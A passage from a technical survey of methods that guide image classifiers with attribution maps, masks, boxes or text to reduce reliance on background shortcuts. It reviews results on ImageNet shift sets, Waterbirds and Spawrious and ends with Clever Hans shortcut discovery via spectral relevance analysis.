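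Chefer, Schwartz and Wolf (2022), in *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness*, used such marks to correct models that had already finished training. They fine-tuned the models (trained them a little further) on a small set of images so that the attribution maps would fall mostly on the object. They call these relevance maps, a name that avoids confusion with a transformer's attention maps, which measure something different.

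### From attention to relevance

An image transformer cuts a picture into patches, in a 14 × 14 grid in these models, and represents each patch by a list of numbers called a token. An extra class token collects information from the others, and the network bases its prediction on this token alone. In each layer, an attention matrix $A$ sets how much each token takes from every other token. Each row of $A$ contains the weights for one token, which add up to 1. A layer has several attention heads that work in parallel, each with its own matrix.

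The class token's row of $A$ looks like a ready-made attribution map. But a head can pay a lot of attention to a patch and still have little effect on the answer. The method that Chefer and colleagues chose therefore multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the class score $s$ with respect to that weight, drops negative values and averages over the $H$ heads:

$$\bar A = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\max\Big(0,\ \frac{\partial s}{\partial A^{h}}\odot A^{h}\Big)$$

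Suppose a layer has two heads, and only the second affects the score for "cow":

| | Attention, head 1 | Gradient, head 1 | Attention, head 2 | Gradient, head 2 | Mean attention | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass patch | 0.6 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Cow patch | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

The grass gets more attention on average, but the cow has ten times the relevance. To combine the layers, the method first sets $R$ to the identity matrix $I$, since each token initially contains only its own information. It then updates $R \leftarrow R + \bar A R$ at every layer. The class token's row of the final $R$ is the relevance map. Every step is differentiable, so the map can be used in a training loss.

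### Three loss terms

Let $R$ now stand for the relevance map of one image, with values from 0 to 1. The mask $S$ is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, $\bar S$ is its reverse, and $p_{\max}$ is the probability of the class that the network currently predicts. MSE is the mean squared difference. The three terms are

$$L_{\text{bg}} = \mathrm{MSE}(R\odot\bar S,\,0),\qquad L_{\text{fg}} = \mathrm{MSE}(R\odot S,\,1),\qquad L_{\text{conf}} = -\log p_{\max}$$

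and training minimises

$$L = 0.8\,\big(2\,L_{\text{bg}} + 0.3\,L_{\text{fg}}\big) + 0.2\,L_{\text{conf}}$$

The weights multiply out to 1.6 for low relevance in the background, 0.24 for high relevance on the object and 0.2 for confidence. Chefer and colleagues give two reasons for the small weight on the object. First, they found that models more often relied too much on the background than too little on parts of the object. Second, the object term pushes the relevance of every object pixel towards 1, although a good classifier may need to concentrate on a few telling details.

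As with gradient penalties, a network can satisfy the background term by reducing its relevance to zero everywhere. The object term penalizes this solution. The confidence term keeps the network's predictions close to the original ones. It rewards whichever class the network already predicts, correct or not, so it needs no labels.

### Results on shifted test sets

Chefer and colleagues fine-tuned seven transformers of different sizes from the ViT, AugReg and DeiT families. They went through 1,500 ImageNet images, three from each of 500 classes, 50 times. People drew the masks for one version, and the masks for the other came from TokenCut, a program that finds the main object using a transformer trained without labels.

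The learning rate for each model was the highest that lowered accuracy by no more than two or three points on 414 ordinary ImageNet images. This rule doesn't need data where the shortcut fails, which several earlier comparisons used for tuning.

The table shows the average change in accuracy over the seven models, in percentage points.

| Test set | What it contains | Masks by people | Automatic masks |
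|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ordinary test images | −0.8 | −0.5 |
| ImageNet-v2 | new photographs collected in the same way | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| ImageNet-A | natural photographs that defeat standard classifiers | +5.8 | +6.1 |
| ObjectNet | objects with controlled backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints | +5.0 | +5.0 |
| ImageNet-R | art, cartoons and sculptures | +2.7 | +2.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | sketches and line drawings | +0.9 | +1.1 |

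On SI-Score, a set of synthetic images, hand-drawn masks gave average gains of 3.6 points for objects in unusual places, 5.2 for rotated objects and 4.3 for objects of unusual size. Automatic masks worked as well as hand-drawn ones, which removes most of the manual work the method requires.

The gains were smallest on drawings and art, where objects often have a plain background or none. We would expect this if the models had become less dependent on backgrounds. The gains were large for so little training, but the models remained weak on the hardest photographs. ViT-B rose from 16.0% to 24.1% on ImageNet-A, and even the best of the seven models got more than half of that set wrong. The gain depended little on which classes were used for training. Across three random choices of the 500 classes, ViT-B averaged 23.6% on ImageNet-A, with a standard deviation of 0.7.

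Chefer and colleagues also fine-tuned five of the models with two older background penalties, GradMask and the loss from *Right for the Right Reasons*. On average, the older penalties raised ImageNet-A accuracy by 1.6 and 1.8 points, and the new method raised it by 5.4. The older penalties barely lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet, while the new method lowered it by 0.8 points. However, Chefer and colleagues had difficulty getting the older penalties to converge and had to tune them separately for each model. These penalties may be a poor fit for transformers, where input gradients are less stable than in convolutional networks, but the comparison still doesn't test each method at its best.

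### Where the gain comes from

To see what each term contributes, they removed or replaced parts of the method for two models:

| Fine-tuning | ViT-B, ImageNet (%) | ViT-B, ImageNet-A (%) | ViT-B, ObjectNet (%) | DeiT-B, ImageNet-A (%) | DeiT-B, ObjectNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5 | 16.0 | 35.1 | 12.9 | 31.4 |
| All three terms | 80.3 | 24.1 | 42.2 | 17.2 | 35.9 |
| No background term | 81.5 | 19.1 | 39.7 | 13.2 | 33.0 |
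| No object term | 80.2 | 24.1 | 41.8 | 17.9 | 35.8 |
| No confidence term | 77.8 | 17.9 | 37.6 | 15.5 | 36.1 |
| True labels instead of confidence | 81.7 | 21.5 | 40.3 | 17.2 | 35.6 |
| Last layer's attention instead of relevance | 80.9 | 21.7 | 40.0 | 15.4 | 34.0 |

The background term matters most and causes most of the accuracy loss on ordinary ImageNet images. The object term adds almost nothing on these test sets, except for two points for ViT-B on ImageNet-R. The confidence term alone seems able to stop the map from collapsing. Keeping only the background term lowered ViT-B's ImageNet accuracy to 66.0%.

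ViT-B still gained 3.1 points on ImageNet-A and 4.6 on ObjectNet without any penalty on the background. Some of the benefit must come from the object term, the confidence term or the extra training. The ablations did not include a run with the confidence term alone, or one with meaningless masks like those Friedrich and colleagues used on digits, so they don't show how much of the gain depends on marking the right region.

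Chefer and colleagues rejected raw attention as a map because earlier research had found it unfaithful. Yet ViT-B still gained 5.7 points on ImageNet-A when trained on raw attention (last row of the table), compared with 8.1 when trained on relevance. Much of the gain may therefore not depend on the map being faithful.

Larger improvements in the relevance maps did not reliably go with larger gains either. The overlap between the relevance map and the object rose by 17.4 points for the large AugReg model (from 43.6% to 61.0%) and by only 7.5 points for the medium-sized one, yet both gained 7.4 points on ImageNet-A. The two DeiT models had the smallest improvements in overlap and the smallest gains on ImageNet-A, so there may be some connection, but seven models are too few to establish it.

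### Classes left out of fine-tuning

The models were fine-tuned on only half of the ImageNet classes, and what they learned evidently generalized beyond those 500 classes. For the three medium-sized models, accuracy on ImageNet-A rose by 6.4 points on the classes used for fine-tuning and by 6.7 on the others. On ObjectNet, the gains were 5.7 and 5.6 points, respectively.

The effect on ordinary ImageNet images was less even. Average accuracy did not change for the classes used in fine-tuning but fell by 1.9 points for the rest, so a developer who checked only the fine-tuned classes would miss the loss.

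The effect also varied a lot between classes. The model often improved on classes with small objects, but tended to get worse on objects that sit in the background or are easier to recognise from their surroundings. On ImageNet-A, pool tables were among the classes with the largest declines. Chefer and colleagues looked at three pictures of pool tables that the model had classified correctly before the training. In all three, the model now predicted something in the foreground, and in two it named that object correctly. In such pictures, the mask can cover a different object from the one the label names.

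### Masks for beaks and wings

A mask of a whole bird marks its beak and its plain back as equally relevant. *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein, 2026) instead uses masks of named parts, such as a long beak or fins, and no person has to choose the parts or draw the masks.

The language model GPT-4o-mini proposes visible attributes for each class. GroundedSAM, a program that outlines whatever a short text describes, then looks for each attribute in 30 images of the class. The researchers keep an attribute if it appears in at least 15% of the images and covers at least 20% of the relevant region. This left 1,852 attributes for 500 classes, fewer than four per class on average. The outlines of these attributes serve as the masks for fine-tuning.

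The fine-tuning closely follows the 2022 method, with three images per class and the same weight on confidence. The relevance map comes from a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for transformers. Relevance outside the named parts has a weight of 1.2 and relevance inside them has a weight of 0.5, a ratio of 2.4, compared with almost 7 in the 2022 method. The area outside the named parts now includes the rest of the object as well as the background.

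The fairest comparison with the 2022 method keeps this training loss and changes only the masks. All figures are accuracies in per cent, and the SI-Score row shows the average over that dataset's three parts.

| Test set | ViT-B, before | ViT-B, whole object | ViT-B, parts | DINOv2, before | DINOv2, whole object | DINOv2, parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 81.5 | 80.3 | 82.6 | 83.2 | 82.0 | 83.6 |
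| ImageNet-A | 16.1 | 24.1 | 26.1 | 17.5 | 25.9 | 27.9 |
| ObjectNet | 35.1 | 41.7 | 42.3 | 36.8 | 43.2 | 43.9 |
| ImageNet-R | 33.8 | 36.0 | 36.7 | 35.2 | 37.1 | 38.0 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 35.5 | 36.0 | 36.3 | 36.8 | 37.1 | 37.6 |
| SI-Score | 42.7 | 48.6 | 49.1 | 44.0 | 49.9 | 50.4 |

Using masks of named object parts instead of whole-object masks added about two points of accuracy on ImageNet-A and less than one on the other shifted sets. Whole-object masks already gave most of the improvement over the original models. Part masks had a clearer advantage on ordinary ImageNet images, where they raised accuracy slightly, while whole-object masks lowered it by more than a point. On these images, part masks also raised accuracy for classes left out of fine-tuning, by an average of 0.35 points across four models, whereas whole-object masks had lowered it.

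The headline gains that Elisha and colleagues report are much larger, with ViT-B rising from 33.3% to 54.3% on ObjectNet and from 30.3% to 48.5% on ImageNet-R. These figures are hard to reconcile with the rest of their results. When they split the ObjectNet classes, ViT-B scored 43.5% on those used for fine-tuning and 41.0% on the others, so its overall score should lie between those two numbers, well below 54.3%. The two sets of results must come from different models or different ways of testing. The direct comparison of masks is safer to rely on, because its whole-object figures for ViT-B almost match those from 2022.

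The thresholds chosen for the attribute filter might not be the best ones for other data, because they were compared on the shifted test sets and both alternatives did worse than no filter. On ImageNet-A, ViT-B reached 27.9% with the chosen thresholds, 26.0% with no filter, 24.6% with a stricter filter and 25.1% with a looser one.

Language models can also propose attributes that nobody could outline in an image, such as "aggressive behaviour" for a lion. GroundedSAM often misses parts that cover less than 2% of the image, such as the beak of a distant bird. For medical or satellite images, Elisha and colleagues recommend having experts or a specialised language model choose the attributes.

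### Copying attention from a teacher

If a network becomes more robust when its map moves to the object, looking in the right place is not necessarily the cause. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (Ponnock, 2026) tested a related claim by controlling attention directly.

The experiments used small transformers and ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. A teacher network first learned from unlabeled images. One group of students started from the teacher's weights and learned the labels through ordinary fine-tuning. A second group started from random weights and learned the labels while copying the teacher's attention in every head and layer. A third group learned from scratch without a teacher.

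Ponnock measured effective robustness, defined here as accuracy on shifted images divided by accuracy on ordinary images of the same classes. The score is an average over ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-v2. A network that scores 88% on ordinary images and 44% on shifted ones has an effective robustness of 0.50. The table gives the range over three runs.

| Training | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Effective robustness |
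|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 84.6–85.0 | 0.417–0.420 |
| Copied attention, stopped early | 82.5–88.0 | 0.437–0.478 |
| Copied attention, full training | 87.9–88.5 | 0.485–0.490 |
| Teacher's weights | 89.0–89.3 | 0.491–0.496 |

The copies were nearly perfect. By Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, the copied attention was 97 times closer to the teacher's than the attention of the students that had started with the teacher's weights. The copying students were still less robust when training stopped, as is common, once ordinary accuracy had levelled off. Full training closed most of the gap, although their attention hardly changed in the meantime. Ponnock suggests that this later gain in robustness came from the features, the information that the tokens carry, but did not measure the features directly.

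The next experiment changed the attention itself. Let $a_i$ be token $i$'s row of the attention matrix, after a threshold removes small values, and let $\bar a$ be the average row. The redundancy of a head with $n$ tokens is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos(a_i,\bar a)$$

which is high when all the tokens look at the same places. Ponnock added a penalty on redundancy at four strengths. The strongest lowered it from 0.468 to 0.444, a change more than half as large as the difference between the copying students and those that started with the teacher's weights.

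More training raises both accuracy and robustness, so Ponnock compared student networks that were equally accurate on ordinary images. To match them, he used copies of each network saved every five passes through the data. The average change in effective robustness ranged from −0.3 to +0.8 percentage points and did not grow with the strength of the penalty. With a second way of matching accuracy, the range was −0.6 to +0.8 points.

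This is weak evidence that redundancy has no effect. With three runs per penalty strength, the 95% intervals extend 2.6 to 7.7 points either side of the averages. Most of them are probably too wide to exclude an effect of about 4 points, which is how much the 2022 fine-tuning raised ViT-B's effective robustness by a similar calculation. The experiment also did not test the effect of raising redundancy, because the penalty could only lower it.

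Copying attention may even have improved effective robustness. The student that stopped earliest had higher effective robustness than the networks trained from scratch, though its ordinary accuracy was lower. But on artificial corruptions such as noise, the one network trained from scratch that Ponnock tested did better than the students that copied attention.

The 2022 method also targets relevance maps rather than attention structure. Redundancy measures whether tokens attend to the same places, regardless of whether those places are on a cow or on the grass. A relevance map depends on the class being explained and, through the gradients, on the information in the tokens and how later layers use it. Two networks with identical attention can therefore have different relevance maps, and a loss on relevance can change a network's features as well as its attention. Ponnock's results do not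 contradict the gains that Chefer and colleagues measured, but they are a good reason not to choose between models by how sensible their attention maps look.

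## Misleading backgrounds and guidance without hand-drawn masks

Hand-drawn masks are expensive, but Chefer and colleagues' image transformers learned as much from object masks that a program drew as from hand-drawn ones. Researchers have also guided models with rough boxes on a few images, a sentence, a mask that a second network learns, or a label that names the background. They have tested these four methods mostly on images of birds and other animals whose surroundings are correlated with the correct label.

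### Birds, dogs and wildlife cameras

Waterbirds comes in two versions. In Waterbirds-95, the one that Sagawa and colleagues used, about 5% of the training images show a bird on the wrong background. In Waterbirds-100, every landbird is over land and every waterbird is over water, so a classifier can fit the training labels equally well using either the bird or the background. The test images show each kind of bird equally often on both backgrounds. The group with the lowest accuracy is usually waterbirds on land.

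Spawrious contains AI-generated pictures of dogs, and the task is to name the breed. In its many-to-many version, each breed appears with two backgrounds during training (e.g. corgis in snow and in forest), and the pairings change in the test images. The hard setting uses the combinations on which a plain classifier does worst.

Terra Incognita contains photographs of wild animals taken by cameras at fixed sites. Each camera always photographs the same scene, so a network can learn the site along with the animal and then fail at a new site.

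### Boxes on one image in a hundred

A bounding box takes much less work to draw than an outline, but the rectangle also takes in some background. Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, compared four training losses for boxes on two large collections of everyday photographs, PASCAL VOC and MS COCO. Their own proposal, the Energy loss, is

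$$L_{\text{Energy}} = -\frac{\sum_i M_i A_i^+}{\sum_i A_i^+}$$

where $M_i$ is 1 inside the box and 0 outside, and $A_i^+$ is the positive attribution at position $i$. The fraction is the share of positive attribution inside the box. An older alternative, the L1 loss, measures the average difference between the mask and the attribution map after scaling the map to a maximum of 1.

Suppose a box covers four cells of the map, and the bird fills two of them. If a network's attribution is spread evenly over the bird and is zero everywhere else, its Energy loss is as low as possible. Its L1 loss is still above zero because the other two cells in the box have no attribution. The L1 loss would reach zero only if the background in the box had as much attribution as the bird.

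The Energy loss gave the best trade-off between classification and the share of attribution inside the box, and the L1 loss gave the best overlap with the box. This is as expected, since each loss did best on the measure closest to its own formula. More usefully, results with the Energy loss barely worsened when the researchers enlarged the boxes by up to 50%, while results with the L1 loss became markedly worse. The Energy loss also put more of the attribution inside the box on the object itself.

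A few boxes were enough to change the attribution maps. On PASCAL VOC, boxes for 1% of the training images (25 images) raised the share of attribution inside the box by up to 23 points and lowered the F1 score by 0.3. Boxes for 10% of the images worked about as well as boxes for all of them. Better maps usually came with slightly worse classification on these photographs, because the context that predicts the label in training also predicts it in the test.

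On Waterbirds-100, where the background is misleading, bounding boxes on a random 1% of the images also improved classification. Worst-group accuracy rose from 43.4% to 56.1% with the Energy loss and to 51.1% with the L1 loss, with standard deviations of two to four points over four runs. Average accuracy rose from 68.7% to 71.2% with the Energy loss and to 69.5% with the L1 loss. Even with the Energy loss, the network misclassified 44% of the waterbirds on land. These figures are for B-cos networks, which are designed so that each score can be split exactly into contributions from the pixels.

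### A sentence instead of a mask

A person who can name the object may not need to draw anything. GALS, a method from Petryk, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification*, starts from phrases such as "a photo of a bird". CLIP turns the phrase and each training image into vectors and scores how well they match. Grad-CAM then shows which parts of the image raise that score, on a 7-by-7 grid. If $A$ is the resulting map, enlarged and scaled to run from 0 to 1, the classifier minimises

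$$L = L_{\text{prediction}} + \lambda \sum_i \left|\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\,(1 - A_i)\right|$$

where $y$ is the classifier's output. This is the gradient penalty from *Right for the Right Reasons* with a soft mask that nobody drew. The same phrases serve the whole dataset, and the user doesn't have to know what the shortcut is.

Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds-95 was 2.9 points higher than with the next-best method, which gave more weight to the rarer class. On Waterbirds-100, the gain over the next-best method, a network with a built-in attention branch, was 15.2 points. CLIP often classified the birds worse than a plain network did. Evidently it can locate a bird without identifying its kind correctly, and the guidance needs only the location.

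In *PARIC*, a later variant, Nautiyal, Arranz Gheorghe and colleagues (2025) combined maps from 50 random variations of CLIP's vectors to allow for ambiguity in the text. Overall accuracy on Waterbirds-100 was 96.7% to 96.8%, compared with 96.7% for GALS, a difference smaller than the spread between runs. They did not report worst-group accuracy. Their figures for GALS are far above those in other studies, so their test was probably easier.

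In the Brown University thesis *Vision-Language Guided Evidence Alignment for Robust Classification*, Yang (2026) obtained much larger gains by changing both the maps and the training. The maps come from WeCLIP+, which combines CLIP with DINO, an image network trained without labels, to extend CLIP's rough map over the whole object. Someone also has to list typical backgrounds, such as shorelines and vegetation, which requires some of the knowledge that GALS did not need.

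Yang doesn't penalise input gradients. The classifier's own map comes from its last layer, where each cell of the feature grid adds a certain amount to the class score. Yang turns both maps into distributions that sum to 1, $P$ for the text-based map and $Q$ for the classifier's, and adds the penalty

$$\lambda \sum_i P_i \log\frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

The classifier first trains on the labels alone, then with the penalty added. The table gives average accuracy over the four groups and worst-group accuracy, both as percentages over five runs.

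| Training | Waterbirds-95, average | Waterbirds-95, worst group | Waterbirds-100, average | Waterbirds-100, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 87.1 | 71.2 ± 0.6 | 70.2 | 40.3 ± 5.5 |
| Linear classifier on CLIP's features | 80.4 | 56.2 | 63.7 | 24.6 |
| Automatic feature reweighting | 91.9 | 90.4 ± 1.1 | 69.6 | 38.4 ± 4.3 |
| GALS | 89.1 | 76.0 ± 1.9 | 79.9 | 57.2 ± 5.5 |
| Yang's method | 90.2 | 87.1 ± 2.7 | 89.1 | 84.8 ± 1.0 |

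Automatic feature reweighting uses no attribution. It retrains the last layer of a plain network and gives more weight to the images that the network predicts poorly, so it doesn't need group labels either. On Waterbirds-95 it beat both attribution methods. On Waterbirds-100 it was no better than plain training, because no training image shows a bird on the wrong background, so no choice of weights can make the bird a better predictor than the background. The text adds information that the training labels don't contain.

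Yang tried 50 settings for each method and kept the setting that did best on the validation images, which show each kind of bird equally often on both backgrounds. The 84.8% result therefore depends on having some images where the shortcut fails, even though the network never trains on them.

Better maps account for only part of the gain. On Waterbirds-100, the GALS penalty with the new maps reached a worst-group accuracy of 40.9%, no better than plain training, while Yang's loss and schedule reached 76.2% with the CLIP maps from GALS. The order of training also mattered. Applying the penalty from the start lowered worst-group accuracy from 84.8% to 63.4%, and training on the maps before the labels lowered it to 44.6%. On Waterbirds-95, applying the penalty from the start gave 65.9%, worse than plain training.

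As with the chest X-rays, a better map did not always mean a better classifier. Yang measured how often the highest point of the map lay on the bird. On Waterbirds-100, GALS and a network that only gave more weight to the rarer class both scored 59.3% on this measure, but worst-group accuracy was 57.2% for GALS and 32.9% for the reweighted network. On Waterbirds-95, reweighting had higher worst-group accuracy than Yang's method, although its maps peaked on the bird in 63.9% of the images, compared with 76.6% for Yang's method.

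Text-based maps fail when CLIP can't find what the text describes, or when the shortcut lies in the same pixels as the object. Petryk and colleagues give the example of judging a person's age when race is the shortcut. Occasional errors in the maps are less serious. When Yang inverted 15% of them, so that they marked everything except the bird, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds-100 fell by less than one percentage point, although Ghitu and colleagues had earlier found that misplaced masks lowered accuracy on digits and skin images.

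### Masks learned along with the classifier

ALIGN doesn't need a person to supply boxes or text. In this method, from Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Attribution to Action*, a small network called the masker learns to mark the relevant parts of each image while the classifier trains. If $f_y$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class, the masker produces a mask $M$ that minimises

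$$\Big(1 - \big[f_y(x\odot M) - f_y(x\odot(1-M))\big]\Big)^2 + 10\,\|M\|_1 + L_{\text{smooth}}$$

The first term is small when the marked part of the image is enough for a confident, correct prediction and the rest is not. The second keeps the mask small, and the third keeps it smooth. The classifier then trains to predict the labels and to bring its Grad-CAM map close to the mask. Training alternates between the two networks.

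These formulas do not favour the animal over its surroundings. If a classifier on Waterbirds-100 relies on water, it will be confident when given only the water and unsure when given only the bird. The masker will then learn to mark the water, and the next round of training will push the classifier's map further towards it. ALIGN can make a classifier concentrate on the evidence it already finds useful, but the method has no independent information about which evidence will still be predictive when the distribution shifts. Hong and colleagues did not test it on Waterbirds.

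They tested ALIGN on Terra Incognita and on VLCS, a benchmark that combines four photo collections that share five classes. ALIGN had the highest accuracy on six of the eight sub-datasets when the test images came from the same site or collection as the training images. The results were weaker under a shift. Each benchmark has 12 ways to train on one site or collection and test on another, and ALIGN had the highest accuracy in eight of these on VLCS but in only one on Terra Incognita. Its average accuracy over the 12 was 65.9% on VLCS, compared with 64.6% for plain training, and 31.8% on Terra Incognita, compared with 31.1%. It had the highest AUC in half of the Terra Incognita tests. The paper reports no measure of spread for these results.

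Hong and colleagues argue that a learned mask is necessary because a poor one can do harm. They tested this by blurring everything outside the mask in the test images. On VOC2007, one of the VLCS collections, a plain network's accuracy fell from 85.4% to 80.0% with masks from SAM, a general program that outlines objects without information about the task. With masks from the learned masker, accuracy was 85.9%. The drop with SAM shows that its masks left out something the network used, but this could just as easily have been useful context as part of the object. The masker learned to keep whatever supported the right answer, and the test images came from the same collection as the training images.

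They also derive a bound on how much a model's squared error can change between two places, in terms of the change in its average output, but the bound doesn't hold. For example, suppose the true value is always 0, and a model always outputs 0.5 in one place but outputs 0 or 1 equally often in the other. Its average output is 0.5 in both places, but its squared error doubles from 0.25 to 0.5. A simpler part of their theory correctly shows that an ideal classifier that sees only part of an object can't do better on familiar data than one that sees all of it.

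### Pixel brightness as a mask

The best evidence for the harm comes from Hong and colleagues, who trained with different masks, replacing the masker's output first with SAM's outlines and then with the brightness of each pixel. A brightness mask marks a pale sky as relevant and a black bear as irrelevant. The version without guidance kept a term that makes the attribution maps of similar images consistent, so it was not quite plain training.

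| Mask | VLCS, mean accuracy (%) | Terra Incognita, mean accuracy (%) | Better than no mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9 | 78.7 | – |
| SAM's outlines | 85.7 | 78.6 | 2 of 8 |
| Pixel brightness | 86.4 | 78.4 | 4 of 8 |
| Learned | 87.4 | 81.0 | 6 of 8 |

Hong and colleagues conclude that guidance from either SAM's outlines or brightness improves on training without guidance, but their accuracy figures only partly support this. SAM's outlines lowered accuracy on six of the eight sub-datasets, which supports their warning about poor masks. Brightness lowered accuracy on four and raised it by 0.7 to 2.0 points on the other four. On VOC2007, brightness matched the learned mask at 86.9%, compared with 85.6% without a mask.

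Those gains can't come from the meaning of the mask. They may be due to chance, or the extra loss may regularize the network, much as weight decay does. A gain of a point or two over unguided training is therefore not evidence that a network has learned to focus on the animal. The learned masks gained only 1.4 points on average over no mask. The comparison with brightness is a better measure of what their content added, and they beat it on all eight sub-datasets, by 1.8 points on average. But all of these tests used familiar sites and collections, so they don't show whether the content matters more when the background changes. In a similar result on digits, Friedrich and colleagues found that meaningless masks helped one method almost as much as correct masks did.

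Waterbirds-100 provides much stronger evidence that the mask's content matters, because researchers can reverse the mask without changing the training images or labels. Rao and colleagues marked everything outside the bounding box as relevant and tested whether the network recognised the background. If such a network labels a waterbird on land as "land", the equivalent answer from a bird classifier would be wrong, so both tests can be scored by the percentage of these birds classed as waterbirds. Without guidance, this was 43.4%. With the Energy loss, it was 56.1% when the mask marked the bird and 37.2% when it marked the background. If the loss only restrained the network in a general way, both figures would have moved in the same direction.

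Petryk and colleagues got a similar result by changing only the text. With phrases such as "a photo of a landscape", the network classified backgrounds better than one without guidance, and worst-group accuracy rose from 72.9% to 80.2%. They also changed the labels of the validation images to match, so tuning may account for some of this gain.

### A second classifier for the background

If somebody knows what the shortcut is but doesn't want to mark where it is, a network can find its location. Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez (2026), in *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)*, train two classifiers side by side. One predicts the label, such as the breed of dog, and the other predicts the confounder, such as snow or jungle. A penalty then pushes their Grad-CAM maps apart:

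$$L = L_{\text{label}} + \lambda_c L_{\text{confounder}} + \lambda_s\, S(G_{\text{label}}, G_{\text{confounder}})$$

Here $S$ measures how similar the two maps are. The method doesn't need masks, but every training image needs a label for its background. Training takes about twice as long as for a single classifier.

Medina and colleagues tested five versions of $S$ on the hard many-to-many setting of Spawrious, with three runs each. They also ran the earlier methods themselves. GroupDRO, the method from Sagawa and colleagues, trains on whichever group is doing worst. DANN trains a network so that a second classifier can't tell from the network's features which environment an image comes from.

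| Training | Average accuracy (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 77.4 ± 2.4 | 54.9 ± 2.5 |
| GroupDRO | 77.7 ± 2.2 | 54.4 ± 1.4 |
| DANN | 76.8 ± 4.8 | 55.4 ± 9.3 |
| eX2L, absolute difference | 82.2 ± 3.9 | 66.3 ± 8.7 |
| eX2L, cosine similarity | 81.4 ± 7.5 | 64.3 ± 13.3 |
| eX2L, soft Dice | 76.1 ± 4.5 | 54.1 ± 7.8 |
| eX2L, structural similarity | 74.2 ± 6.6 | 46.1 ± 11.9 |
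| eX2L, Jensen–Shannon distance | 60.8 ± 24.1 | 38.0 ± 36.1 |

The best version beat DANN, which had the highest worst-group accuracy of the earlier methods, by 5.5 points on average and 10.9 points in the worst group. The worst-group lead is uncertain because it rests on three runs, with spreads of about nine points for both methods. The three versions that penalise similarity differently from the top two did worse in the worst group than plain training.

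Part of eX2L's benefit comes from drawing training images equally from every combination of label and background in the data. In a trial on Waterbirds, its best version reached a worst-group accuracy of 85.7% on validation images with this sampling and 53.4% with ordinary sampling. Medina and colleagues do not report results for a plain network with equal sampling, which would show how much the map penalty adds.

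GroupDRO is the fairest comparison because it used the same sampling and needs the same labels. The version of eX2L that did best on Spawrious beat GroupDRO on Waterbirds, with 87.5% against 86.0% in the worst group, but did worse on an easier Spawrious setting, with 88.1% against 90.3%. On the celebrity portraits, where hair colour is the label and gender the confounder, the two methods tied at 84.1% once eX2L used cosine similarity. Hair helps to reveal both hair colour and gender, so the label and confounder maps have to overlap. On the hard Spawrious setting, eX2L's lead over GroupDRO shrank from 11.9 points to 2.8 when the researchers used a larger network, ConvNeXt-Base.

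The method also assumes that the second classifier looks at the background. But in the Spawrious training images, the dog's breed helps to predict the background, so the second classifier could partly rely on the dog. The penalty would then push the main classifier away from using the dog. On Waterbirds-100, the bird label and the background label agree on every training image, so the two classifiers would have identical tasks, and the loss would not determine which one learned the bird.

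## Finding a shortcut that nobody has named

Most of the training methods described so far need a mask, a phrase or a label for the background. If the shortcut lies on the object itself, a mask of the object doesn't help, and somebody has to find the shortcut first. Attribution maps have exposed several shortcuts that researchers didn't expect. But the maps have done much worse in controlled tests where the people looking at them didn't know what to look for.

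### A source tag on pictures of horses

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, compared two classifiers on the 9,963 photographs in PASCAL VOC 2007. One was a pretrained neural network, and the other was an older kind of classifier based on Fisher vectors, which summarise small patches of an image. Both recognised horses well. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) showed that the network relied on the horse and rider, while the older classifier relied mostly on the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming their source. Nobody had noticed that such tags were typical of horse pictures.

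The researchers confirmed this by editing images. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures greatly weakened the older classifier's decision but hardly affected the network's. Pasting a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". The "Clever Hans" of the title was a horse in early twentieth-century Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its examiner's body language.

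### Grouping the maps

Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) to sort large numbers of maps into groups. It computes an LRP map for every image of a class and shrinks the maps to the same small size. It then links each map to the maps most similar to it. Delzer and Bender describe a common choice for the strength of the link between maps $h_i$ and $h_j$:

$$s_{ij} = \exp\Big(-\frac{\|h_i-h_j\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big)$$

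where $\sigma$ sets how quickly the strength falls with distance. Let $S$ be the table of these strengths, and let $D$ be a diagonal matrix that holds the sum of each row of $S$. The method computes the eigenvalues of

$$L = I - D^{-1}S$$

and looks for a large gap between successive eigenvalues, starting from the smallest. The number of eigenvalues before the gap suggests the number of groups.

For example, suppose two maps highlight the tag and two highlight the horse. The link within each pair has strength 1, and every link between the pairs has strength 0.1. The eigenvalues of $L$ are then 0, 0.33, 1.83 and 1.83. The large gap between the second and third eigenvalues suggests two groups. The eigenvector for 0.33 is $(1, 1, -1, -1)$, and maps whose entries have the same sign belong to the same group. With more maps, an ordinary clustering program uses the first few eigenvectors to divide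 the maps into groups, and a person looks at examples from each group.

For the older classifier, SpRAy found four groups of horse pictures. The maps highlighted a horse and rider in one group, and hurdles and other riding equipment in another. In the remaining two, they highlighted the source tag. One of these groups contained upright pictures and the other wide ones, probably because resizing the maps to the same shape moves the tag to a different position in each.

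Using SpRAy, the researchers also found a shortcut in the neural network that they had missed when they inspected maps for all 20 classes by hand. The network accepts only square images, so their software padded the edges of non-square ones. In aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network used it to recognise aeroplanes. Changing how the software padded the images strongly affected the network's output.

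### Searching a thousand classes

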